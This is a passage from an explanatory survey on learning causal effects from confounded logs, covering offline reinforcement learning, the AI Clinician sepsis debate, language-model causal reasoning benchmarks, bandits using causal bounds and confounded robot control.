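Zhu and colleagues recommend acting on a world model's suggestion only when the predicted benefit exceeds a bound on the possible error. They tested this rule with language models choosing software tools for tasks. One small model completed 63% of tasks on its own, 51% when it always accepted the world model's suggestions, and 92% with the rule. But the theory behind the rule requires error bounds calibrated on cases where the true result is known, and a log of one policy's actions may not provide such cases.

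### When the log is confounded

Pessimism accounts for actions being rare in the log, but confounding can be just as bad for common actions. In the earlier hospital example, records that left out severity showed recovery rates of 46% with a drug and 54% without it, although 55% of patients would recover if everyone were treated and 45% if no one were.

With 100,000 patients, half of whom got the drug, the margin of error on each recovery rate is about 0.4 percentage points. A pessimistic agent would value the drug at 45.6% and no drug at 53.6%, and would confidently choose no drug. The agent's set of plausible models doesn't include the true model, because the agent built the set assuming that severity didn't matter.

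In a confounded decision process, hidden causes can affect the reward and the next state as well as the action. da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the correct value of a policy as

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′, r} P(s′, r | s, do(a)) × (r + γ V^π(s′))

An ordinary algorithm uses P(s′, r | s, a) instead, so it can be wrong about both the immediate reward and the next state. Even the corrected equation needs a state that captures whatever carries over from one step to the next, which a lasting hidden trait such as frailty would violate. The main ways to identify or bound the interventional probabilities are the same as for single decisions, but their assumptions must hold at every step.

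| Tool | What it provides | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Changes in the action that the hidden cause didn't produce | It affects the reward and the next state only through the action |
| Proxies | A bridge function that corrects for the hidden cause | They are of the right kinds and vary enough with the hidden cause |
| Records from several sites | Pieces of the answer that no single site has | The analyst knows which mechanisms the sites share |
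| Bounds | A worst case for each action | Hidden causes are no stronger than the assumed limit, or rewards have a known minimum |

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines the first three. For example, records from one hospital might identify how a treatment affects the reward, and records from another how it affects the next state. The method uses instruments, negative controls or proxies to estimate these effects for the place where the agent will work. It then applies pessimism to allow for the limited sample. For series of decisions, the algorithm also assumes linear relationships and bell-shaped noise.

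Liao and colleagues mention other recent combinations. Wang and others (2024) used a recorded mechanism between the action and its outcome, and Chen and others (2025) used instruments and negative controls to learn policies that improve a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its average. Carranza and Athey (2025) look for a policy whose worst-case loss is small across mixtures of the sites in the data, without trying to identify the causal effects at a particular new site. Their method therefore protects against differences between the sites in the data but not against something entirely new.

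Tests of such methods mostly use simulations, where researchers know the hidden cause. In one set of simulations, da Costa Cunha and colleagues found that adjusting for a proxy raised an agent's reward by 65%. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often real records contain a suitable proxy.

Bian and colleagues address a different problem, in which the log records the wrong action. A nurse may chart a dose late, or a doctor may order a drug that the patient never receives. The patient's next state depends on the treatment they received, so it can serve as a proxy for the true action. The method requires the charting error to be unrelated to the reward and the next state, given the current state and the true action. The charted action must also be more informative than a random guess. The method doesn't correct for hidden causes of the treatment.

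### The AI Clinician

These problems combine in research on treating sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. The program assigned each four-hour period of a patient's stay to one of 750 states. It estimated how likely a patient was to move from one state to another under each of 25 possible treatments, then looked for the policy with the best expected survival.

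They reported that the program's policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. In a second large group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doses from doctors matched the program's recommendations. Both findings came from records, and critics found problems with this kind of evidence.

#### Do matching doses save lives?

Gottesman's group, which included Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician, tested the argument from matching doses on a similar policy. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses and got a U-shaped curve, lowest where the two agreed, which seemed to support the policy. But they got similar curves for a policy that never treated anyone and for one that chose treatments at random.

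For the policy that never treats, the difference equals the dose the patient received. Patients on low doses were less ill and died less often, so the policy appears to do best where doctors agreed with it. The random policy produced almost the same curve because four of the five dose levels were close to zero compared with the largest doses.

#### Why giving no drugs scored well

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that, oddly, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski's team fitted for the original paper.

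Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, get no drugs and survive. The other 20 are severely ill and get drugs, and half of them die. The survival rate under the doctors' policy is 90%. Importance weighting evaluates the policy of never giving drugs using only the 80 untreated patients, so it estimates a survival rate of 100%. Untreated severe cases would get large weights and correct the estimate, but there are none in the data. Gottesman and colleagues found this selection effect in their own records, where never treating also seemed to be the best policy.

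Jeter and colleagues argue that a learned policy can also get a better score by disagreeing with the doctors about patients who are likely to die, because those deaths then hardly count. They rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. The best learned policy had an estimated mortality of about 30%, compared with 40% among the real patients. Yet for one patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for hours, the policy recommended no treatment.

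This was a reconstruction made without the original code, and it used different patients and one-hour periods, so it doesn't prove that the AI Clinician would have made the same recommendation. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), where they described their approach in more detail and said it could produce useful recommendations.

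#### What the states leave out

The four-hour periods may hide the reason for a treatment. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, then recovers after a vasopressor, all within one period. The period's summary could show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, as if the doctor had treated someone who didn't need it. The collapse is then a hidden confounder, even though the hospital's monitors recorded it.

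Recommendations can also depend on arbitrary choices about how to group patients. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices. Policies using 200 states agreed with it on 14%. Using more states keeps more information but leaves less data for each state. With 750 states and 25 treatments, their 19,275 patients would provide only about 13 examples of each combination on average, and far fewer for unusual treatments.

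Other information may be missing from the records. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) discusses patients who move to comfort care near the end of life. Guidelines generally recommend more support as blood lactate, a marker of severe illness, rises. But doctors also withdraw blood pressure drugs (vasopressors) from dying patients, and the data don't label these withdrawals as comfort care. An algorithm may therefore learn to reduce treatment as patients get sicker.

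Ren and Liao compared two models. One was trained to imitate the doctors and received earlier treatments as input, while the other received only the patient's condition and was also trained to improve on the doctors' choices. The imitation model predicted the doctors' doses much more accurately and scored slightly higher on fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 against 63.4). The researchers then raised the lactate values in the test records and left everything else unchanged. The imitation model's recommended treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered at extreme lactate values, while the other model's rose by about 10%.

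This suggests that the more dangerous model got the better standard score. However, the test measured agreement with guidelines, not survival, and changing lactate alone may create patients unlike any real ones. The second model also lacked information on which patients were in comfort care. Its training reweighted the recorded data, which can't generally correct for a hidden cause.

#### Later evidence

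Missing data can make such a system hard to move to another setting. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an attempt to apply the AI Clinician to emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour. According to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, most AI models for intensive care were still in development or validation. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends treating most of these algorithms' outputs as hypotheses, because the assumption of no hidden confounding is rarely true.

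*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes that a system meant to improve on current care will necessarily sometimes recommend treatment that differs from what doctors would choose, often without an explanation. The doctor then has to decide whether the recommendation is an improvement or a mistake, with no agreed correct dose to compare it with.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 recorded patients were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the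 advice would have been right only 31.8% of the time. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. The researchers think that weak recommendations helped because they prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. The experiment measured the quality of the physicians' decisions, so it doesn't show whether the advice would save lives.

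## Do language models trained on recorded data learn what actions cause?

The AI Clinician learned from records of one kind of decision. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which covers almost every kind of decision that people write about. Someone who claims that such a model understands cause and effect could mean any of these things:

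- The model can repeat causal facts from its training text, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.
- It can carry out a causal analysis. Given the kidney-stone table, for example, it can spot that stone size is a confounder and reweight the success rates.
- It can tell what an action would do even though nobody has tried it.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that a model will succeed at the others. A model may list the dangers of smoking correctly but misread a table. Even if it reads tables perfectly, it may have no way to predict what a new valve setting would do in a particular chemical plant.

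### What text contains

Passive records almost never determine the effects of actions, but a model trained only on text may still learn them, because text isn't purely observational. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. A report of a randomised trial contains an experimental result, and so does a programmer's post about changing one line of code and watching a bug disappear. Text also contains explanations, from which a reader can learn which of several correlated features mattered.

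However, the training text also contains confounded findings. A model trained on medical writing from before the Women's Health Initiative could have repeated the mistaken claim that hormone therapy protects against heart disease as fluently as the correct claim that smoking is harmful.

Critics have called language models "causal parrots" because they may only recite what people have written about causes. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) describes a test, Corr2Cause, in which reciting doesn't help. Models are told which abstract variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. Models trained specifically for the test did well until researchers renamed the variables.

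Roy and Parbhoo also offer a proof that models can't separate causal graphs with nearly identical descriptions, but the proof assumes a simplified kind of training that barely changes a model's internal features. Their main example is a chain and a fork, which are Markov equivalent, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell from such statements which was correct.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

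Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn how to experiment from recordings of an expert's experiments. Suppose each recording shows the expert changing every variable in a system in turn, then using the results to reach a goal. The experiments always follow the same sequence, so they are easy to copy. An agent that copies them in a new system is running its own experiments, which give it the information it needs to reach the goal. In principle, it can then choose the right action even if the new system works differently from all those in the recordings.

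They tested this argument on systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode. The agent learned only by imitation, which meant predicting the expert's actions. In the test, it had five steps to experiment before it had to make a particular variable as large as possible. D never affected E in the recordings, although a common cause sometimes made them correlated. In the test systems, however, the strongest influences on E ran through D.

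The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value. A follow-up experiment showed that the agent had to intervene in the new system, not just watch it. The agent had therefore learned from the recordings how to experiment, and used its own interventions to find out what caused what in the new system.

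Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these features counted in each episode. The agent earned a reward for choosing the object that was unique in that feature. It could find out which feature counted by changing objects with a magic wand and seeing what earned a reward. Lampinen and colleagues wrote a text version of this task for Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever counted. In new episodes, Chinchilla could discover that the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

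Explanations could even make up for confounded data. In another set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. In later tests, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations supplied the missing assumption about which feature mattered, and a wrong explanation would presumably have influenced the agents just as much.

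These conditions were favourable because the systems were small, the expert was close to perfect, and the agent had enough time to test everything that mattered.

### Causal confusion

An agent that learns only from recordings, without experiments, can learn the wrong cause. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their driving example, a neural network learns when to brake by imitating a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road.

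Suppose the driver brakes ten times in an hour, for three seconds each time, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only for the first picture of each braking and the first picture after the braking ends. That is 20 errors in 36,000 pictures, so the rule would be more than 99.9% accurate on held-out recordings. But a car that followed it would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. Covering the dashboard could therefore make the network drive better, even though it would have less information.

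The network's inputs included the real cause, unlike in the examples with hidden confounders, but it used the light instead because the light better predicted what the driver was about to do. De Haan and his colleagues proposed training the network to drive with many different selections of its inputs, then identifying the right selection with some test drives or by asking the expert questions.

Both lines of work began with agents that learned only by imitation. Developers now commonly train language models further by having them act and scoring the results. Lampinen and colleagues expected this to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training. This training also exposes a model to the consequences of its own choices, which may reduce self-delusion, where a model treats its own action as evidence of what an expert knew. More recent research has mostly measured how well such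 models analyse data and choose experiments.

### Carrying out an analysis

Sawarni and colleagues tested one language model, GPT-5.3, on real datasets, and only 38% of its designs were right in every part. In 42 of the 108 incorrect designs, it made the serious error of leaving out variables it needed to adjust for. In 28, it made the less serious error of giving the effect at a cutoff the wrong technical name. In 24 cases, all about home visits to young children, it mistook an observational study for a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment".

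The model's numerical estimates were better than its designs. They fell within the reference answer's 95% interval 83% of the time, and only two questions produced a significant effect in the opposite direction to a significant reference result. But the questions came from published studies and textbooks, where someone had already chosen a suitable design, so they test reasoning about a design but don't test whether a model can tell that no design would work.

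*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes questions whose right answer is that the data can't determine the effect. Each task comes with a table of data and an invented story that describes the causal graph in words. In one story, a subsidy and the permeability of the soil both influence whether farmers irrigate. Permeability, which nobody has measured, also affects erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, but as with the drug shortages, the graph alone doesn't identify irrigation's average effect on erosion over all cases.

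GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6%, but its provider's safety filter blocked some of the tasks. Each run had only about 34 tasks of this type, and the pass rate combines questions where the model should abstain with questions where it should answer. The test is relevant to identifiability, but the story gives the model the correct causal graph. With real records, the model would also have to consider possible confounders that nobody had mentioned.

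### Choosing experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared answering a causal question with working out what to investigate. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of simple questions correctly when they were allowed to collect data. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all of them correctly, while GPT-6 Astra got 62% right.

In the harder part of ACED, an agent must work out why the output of a greenhouse, data centre or other system has dropped. It has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments before it recommends a fix. The records contain traps, such as confounding that makes a helpful change look harmful. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help. To succeed, the agent must achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause mostly correctly.

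GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, each averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best models at answering questions it was given, succeeded in less than 4%. The table shows how far each model got in its first run, as a share of all systems.

| | Tested a useful control by itself | Tried a fix that works | Recommended a fix that works | Also explained the cause |
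|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The two GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls but often failed to find the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. No model repaired more than 6% of systems with two independent causes. Limited memory was part of the problem. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, and when Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its success rate rose from 41% to 56%.

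A simple script fixed 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. Correlations can therefore help identify which controls to test, even when they are a poor basis for deciding how to act.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 6,727 episodes. In each episode, the agent had to find the direct causes of an outcome using a limited budget for observations and experiments. The variables had random names, so the agent couldn't rely on remembered facts. If changing a variable changes the outcome, the effect may still pass through another variable. The agent can rule this out with a controlled experiment, which holds the other variables fixed.

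They attributed 94.4% of the errors that they could trace in systems with linear effects, and 84.5% in systems with nonlinear effects, to poor experimental design. The most common failures included never testing a variable and testing it without holding the others fixed. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from controlled experiments, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with nine when the experiments had left the other variables free to change.

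The 94.4% figure mostly describes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the traced errors. It also excludes the observational data that the agents had bought. All the variables were recorded, so adjustment could have identified the direct effects without experiments. Liu and colleagues applied this adjustment to the agents' own data and counted the result as evidence whenever it was correct. The share of errors they could attribute to missing or inadequate evidence then fell from 94.0% to 31.3%. For most of the other errors, the agent had the data it needed but hadn't analysed them correctly. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, found exactly the right causes every time.

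A smaller study also found that conventional methods could beat language models. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) had agents recover a whole causal graph with a limited number of experiments. The PC algorithm, with an added rule for choosing experiments, scored 42.7% for getting the arrows right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, random graphs 23.6% and GPT-5.4 22.9%. Deb and colleagues treat these results mainly as a check on the benchmark itself.

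*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on a game with hidden mechanisms. The agent designs drones and can send out 200 of them in up to ten batches, but it sees damage only on the drones that survive. In one scenario, a working antenna reveals a drone's position to the enemy, so many of the survivors have broken antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna will lose more drones.

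Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, reached an average survival rate of 68.0% with its final designs. The best possible designs would have reached 78–85%, and random ones reached 52%. AI judges credited agents with causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions, so many of the better designs probably came from trial and error. When the researchers removed the bias towards surviving drones from the records, the agents' average survival rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. All 30 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the newest models may do better.

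| Test | Can the agent experiment? | Are there hidden causes? | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | No | The reference design deals with them | Reasoning about a design |
| Leban and colleagues | No | Yes, but the story describes them | Reasoning about identifiability, given the graph |
| Chen and colleagues, *ACED* repairs | Yes | Yes | Choosing and combining experiments |
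| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Choosing experiments and analysing the results |
| Chen and colleagues, *CausalGame* | Yes | Yes, in many scenarios | Noticing biased records and testing alternatives |

In the tests that allow experiments, the agent can usually get the information it needs, so a low score mostly reflects a lack of skill. Better models could score much higher on them without getting better at learning effects from records that don't identify those effects.

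### Effects that nobody has tried

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible policy. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

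The switch and lamp illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the switch runs the lamp in a fraction q of minutes and the hidden timer runs it in the rest. An agent bets on whether the lamp will be on, after hearing what people are about to do. With probability m, somebody will hold the switch on. Otherwise, somebody will force the lamp off. The lamp will then be on with probability

m × (0.5 + 0.5q)

The agent should bet on the lamp being on if this is more than one half, that is, when m is above 1/(1 + q). If an agent that always bets correctly changes its bet at m = 0.8, q must be 0.25. Anyone who watches its bets can work out how far the switch controls the lamp, so the agent must have had that information. An agent that changed its bet at 0.75 would be acting as if q were 0.33. This would lower its chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, so an agent with a small regret can have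 only a small error about q.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every change of a certain kind. These changes can set or shift any variable in the environment, including those the agent can't see, and can occur in random mixtures.
- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the environment that determines the reward. A bet or a diagnosis fits this description, but a treatment doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would extend to such cases.
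- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so that some changes require a different decision.

Even then, the result holds for all environments except a set of measure zero. To simplify the problem, Richens and Everitt assume the agent knows what has changed. Coping with unknown changes would be harder and would require at least as much knowledge.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge each patient's risk without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need similar knowledge. It wouldn't have to store it as a causal graph, since the theorem shows only that someone could reconstruct the causal model from its decisions.

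The theorem implies that no training method can guarantee this kind of robustness if the training data don't identify the causal model. For example, the log of the switch and lamp is the same for every value of q, so an agent with no other information can't learn when to change its bet. An agent that faces fewer kinds of change may need to know less. The theorem doesn't show that training on text produces an agent with this robustness.

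A language model's training data include reports of experiments, which can identify many effects. A model might also predict the effect of an untried drug from what is known about similar ones. That prediction could well be right, but it depends on the assumption that the new drug works in the same way.

Training a model to make predictions may not teach it to use causal information even when the data contain it. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) studied this in four models that forecast numbers instead of text. A user can give such a model a planned series of prices and ask what sales to expect. If a shop has always raised its prices when demand was high, its records will show high prices alongside high sales, and the model may predict that raising prices will increase sales.

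Bai simulated systems in which a confounder affected both the control and the outcome, and compared the answers four models gave when given confounded records with those they gave when given randomised ones. When the confounder was hidden, all four gave confounded answers. Bai also built pairs of systems with identical records but different effects, then made the effects identifiable. Ordinary regression recovered the full difference between the effects, while the models Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 recovered 75% and 34% of it.

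Bai could tell from the two models' internal activations whether the records were randomised, with 94–96% accuracy, but this information had little effect on the models' forecasts. A few minutes of further training on 3,000 simulated series with interventions reduced the confounding in their answers by up to 83%. Such training can teach a model to make better use of the information in its input, but not to distinguish between two systems with identical records.

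## How much intervention is needed when risky exploration is barred?

Holding the switch on for ten minutes would probably be enough to tell whether the timer or the switch ran the lamp, even though a million minutes of records could not settle it. If the timer ran the lamp, the chance of it staying on for all ten minutes would be 1 in 1,024.

Most effects take longer to measure because they show up only in averages. The useless exam course seemed to raise the pass rate by 8 points because motivated staff chose it. To have an 80% chance of telling the true effect of zero from the log's 8 points, the company would need to randomly assign about 1,200 people to take the course or not. Detecting a bias of 4 points would take four times as many. Enlarging the log would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the experiment.

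### Correcting a large log with a small experiment

After the experiment, the log is still useful for estimating effects in smaller groups. Suppose the 1,200 people are spread evenly across 20 jobs. With 60 people per job, the standard error for each job is about 13 points, so the experiment can't show who benefits. A log of 40,000 people has a standard error of about 2 points per job, but its estimates are biased. If the bias is the same in every job, the company can estimate it using the whole experiment and subtract it from each of the log's estimates. The corrected estimates each have a standard error of about 4 points.

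Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, developed a version in which the bias can vary with people's recorded characteristics, x. Write ω(x) for the effect that the log appears to show and τ(x) for the true effect. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate ω(x) from the log with any standard method.
2. Calculate a rough estimate of the effect for each person in the experiment. If a coin toss decided the treatment, this is 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one. Single values are wildly inaccurate, but their average is the true effect.
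3. Fit a simple function, such as a straight line, to the gap between these values and ω(x). Add it to ω(x) for everyone, including people unlike those in the experiment.

The effect can follow any pattern that the log has enough data to estimate, but the bias must be simple enough to extrapolate beyond the experiment. Suppose comparing a log with an experiment shows that the log overstates a drug's benefit by 4 points at age 40, 6 at 50 and 8 at 60, and the experiment included nobody older. Extending this trend in a straight line gives an overstatement of 12 points at age 80. If the log shows a 15-point benefit at that age, the corrected estimate is 3 points. But if the overstatement stays at 8 points after age 60, the true benefit is 7 points, and the data from the log and the experiment are consistent with both figures.

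The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way inside and outside the experiment. This fails if, for example, patients take their pills more reliably because they know researchers are watching. Still, Kallus and colleagues assume less than unconfoundedness, since a bias of zero is one of the straight lines the method can fit.

The researchers tested the method on the Tennessee STAR experiment, which randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They made a confounded log from 4,218 first-graders by leaving out the better-scoring half of the pupils in small classes. The experimental sample contained only rural and inner-city pupils, while the log also included suburban and other urban pupils. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than those from either source alone. The test was favourable, though, because the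 researchers used the same rule to create the bias in both kinds of area, which made the bias likely to carry over.

### Judging language models from usage logs

Companies often compare language models by how users rated them in ordinary use. A user who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries highly. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) combine a log of these ratings with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. They also use replay, running each model again on stored prompts to see what it would have written.

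In an invented example, half of all users are satisfied with 90% of short summaries and 30% of long ones. The other half are satisfied with 30% of short ones and 70% of long ones. Model A writes a short summary 90% of the time and model B 30% of the time. If the first group always chooses A and the second always chooses B, the logged satisfaction rate will be 84% for A and 58% for B.

In the experiment, short summaries satisfy 60% of users and long ones 50%, because both groups of users see both kinds. Replay shows how often each model writes each kind. Model A would therefore satisfy 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59% of all users and model B 53%, so the real gap between them is 6 points, not 26.

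With x for the prompt, a for the model and m for its output, the general formula is

E[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ_m P(m | x, a) r(x, m)

where r(x, m) is the average rating of that output in the experiment. The log doesn't appear in the formula. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and replay are enough to identify the answer, and they use the log only to make the estimate of r less noisy.

The proof assumes that a model affects ratings only through what it writes, so speed and brand must not matter. It also assumes that the user's hidden traits don't affect the output once the prompt is fixed. The second assumption is reasonable for a single reply but fails in a conversation, where the user's reactions shape what the model writes next. The result covers only models that took part in the experiment.

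One test involved choosing among 20 models for summarising news articles. The table shows the average regret, which is how far the chosen model's summary scored below the best available summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | 2,000 logged ratings, 20 randomised | 2,000 logged, 200 randomised | 20,000 logged, 20 randomised | 20,000 logged, 200 randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
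| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

With 20 randomised ratings, about one per model, adding the log helped noticeably. With 200, the experiment alone did slightly better than the experiment combined with the log. But the experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so its improvement from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew was presumably due to chance. Most of the gaps between methods are no larger than that.

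Using the log alone worked surprisingly well, which suggests that the confounding seldom changed which model looked best. It worked less well when the scoring was nearly pass-or-fail. Regret then averaged about 0.048 with the log alone, 0.042 with pooling and 0.038 with the experiment alone. In a second test, on software patches, the best way to use the log depended on whether the score rewarded fixing the bug or writing a small, focused patch.

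Jin and Syrgkanis built both logs by resampling stored outputs under rules they chose. The results therefore don't show how strong confounding is in real usage logs or whether 200 ratings would be enough elsewhere.

### Trying only what the log leaves open

An agent that may experiment as it goes can use a log to decide what is worth trying, but counting logged cases as its own trials can be worse than having no log. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, action 0 was taken in a fifth of 5,000 logged cases and never succeeded, while action 1 succeeded 37.5% of the time. If the agent chose for itself, action 0 would succeed 40% of the time and action 1 only 30%. An agent that pooled its results with the log would need 3,000 tries of action 0 before the pooled success rate reached even 30%. In simulations, such an agent had not fully corrected the bias after 10,000 rounds.

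The log can still give a range for each action's success rate, using bounds like those for the hospital's drug. Gong, You and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds*, build these ranges into a standard bandit algorithm:

1. Calculate a lower limit l and an upper limit h for each action from the log.
2. Drop any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit.
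3. For each remaining action, calculate an optimistic estimate: its average result so far plus √(2σ² log(2t/δ)/n). Here n is how often the agent has tried it, t is the current round, δ is a small allowed chance of error and σ² is the largest variance that the range permits. An untried action gets the maximum of 1.
4. If the optimistic estimate is above h, replace it with h.
5. Take the action with the highest estimate, record the result and return to step 3.

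The next table applies their theorem to four invented treatments over 10,000 rounds.

| Treatment | Range from the log | True success rate | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45–60% | 55% | Nearly all the rest |
| B | 20–40% | 30% | None |
| C | 30–50% | 40% | At most 4 |
| D | 30–80% | 40% | At most about 820 |

Treatments C and D are equally good, but with the log the agent doesn't have to test C at length, because its estimate for C can't exceed 50%, while its optimistic estimate for A almost always stays above A's true rate of 55%. Gong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns reliably in every such problem can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

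Bounds that assume nothing about hidden causes never eliminate an action at step 2, but the cap at step 4 can still help. In another version of the two-action example, action 1 succeeds 10% of the time, and the bounds from the log place its success rate between 10% and 30%. The capped algorithm settles on action 0 almost immediately. In the original version, the cap is 50%, which is above action 0's true rate of 40%, and the algorithm does no better than one that starts without a log.

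*Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) narrows the assumption-free bounds by assuming that the agent knows how common each value of the hidden cause is. It also applies the method to an agent that cares about its worst outcomes instead of its average. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses bounds from other environments in the same way, first dropping actions and then limiting how optimistic the agent can be about the rest.

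If the bounds are wrong, the agent may drop the best action and never find out. Gong and colleagues widen the bounds to allow for errors due to a limited log, but this covers only errors whose maximum size is known.

None of these algorithms identifies dangerous actions. An action that nobody has taken has a range of 0 to 100%, so an optimistic agent would try it first. A ban on holding a relief valve shut therefore has to be a separate rule that removes the action before the algorithm starts.

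### Confounded continuous control

A robot has too many possible movements to keep a range for each one. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, instead use the log to estimate an upper bound φ(s) on how much reward the robot could earn from each state s. While the robot learns by trial and error, it receives the adjusted reward

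r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where r is the real reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount for later steps. The adjustment encourages moves towards states that the log suggests are promising. It doesn't change which policy is best, because the added terms cancel along any path except for the starting value.

The calculation is like the Atari program's, except that whenever the demonstrator took a different action, it assumes the best possible reward and next state instead of the worst. Because the movements were continuous, Juliani and colleagues had to approximate the bound with neural networks, so their proof that the bound is valid doesn't cover the version they tested.

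One study used 18 confounded tasks in which simulated robots lacked sensor readings that the demonstrators could use. A one-legged robot that couldn't sense the angle of its thigh joint scored 1,450 without the log and 2,762 with the study's method, compared with about 3,300 for a robot with every sensor. The method had a higher average score than learning without the log in 15 of the 18 tasks, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Adjusting the reward with a standard method that ignores confounding usually lowered scores.

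Memory was sometimes more useful than the log. On one task with a two-legged running robot, an agent that could remember past observations scored 7,957, while the new method scored 2,055. On a walking task, the agent with memory scored 1,105 and the new method scored 4,295. Neither approach helped much when four joint and body angles were missing from the one-legged robot's observations.

The robots learned for one to three million simulated steps and fell during training. The method can speed up learning, but it doesn't make the early attempts safe.

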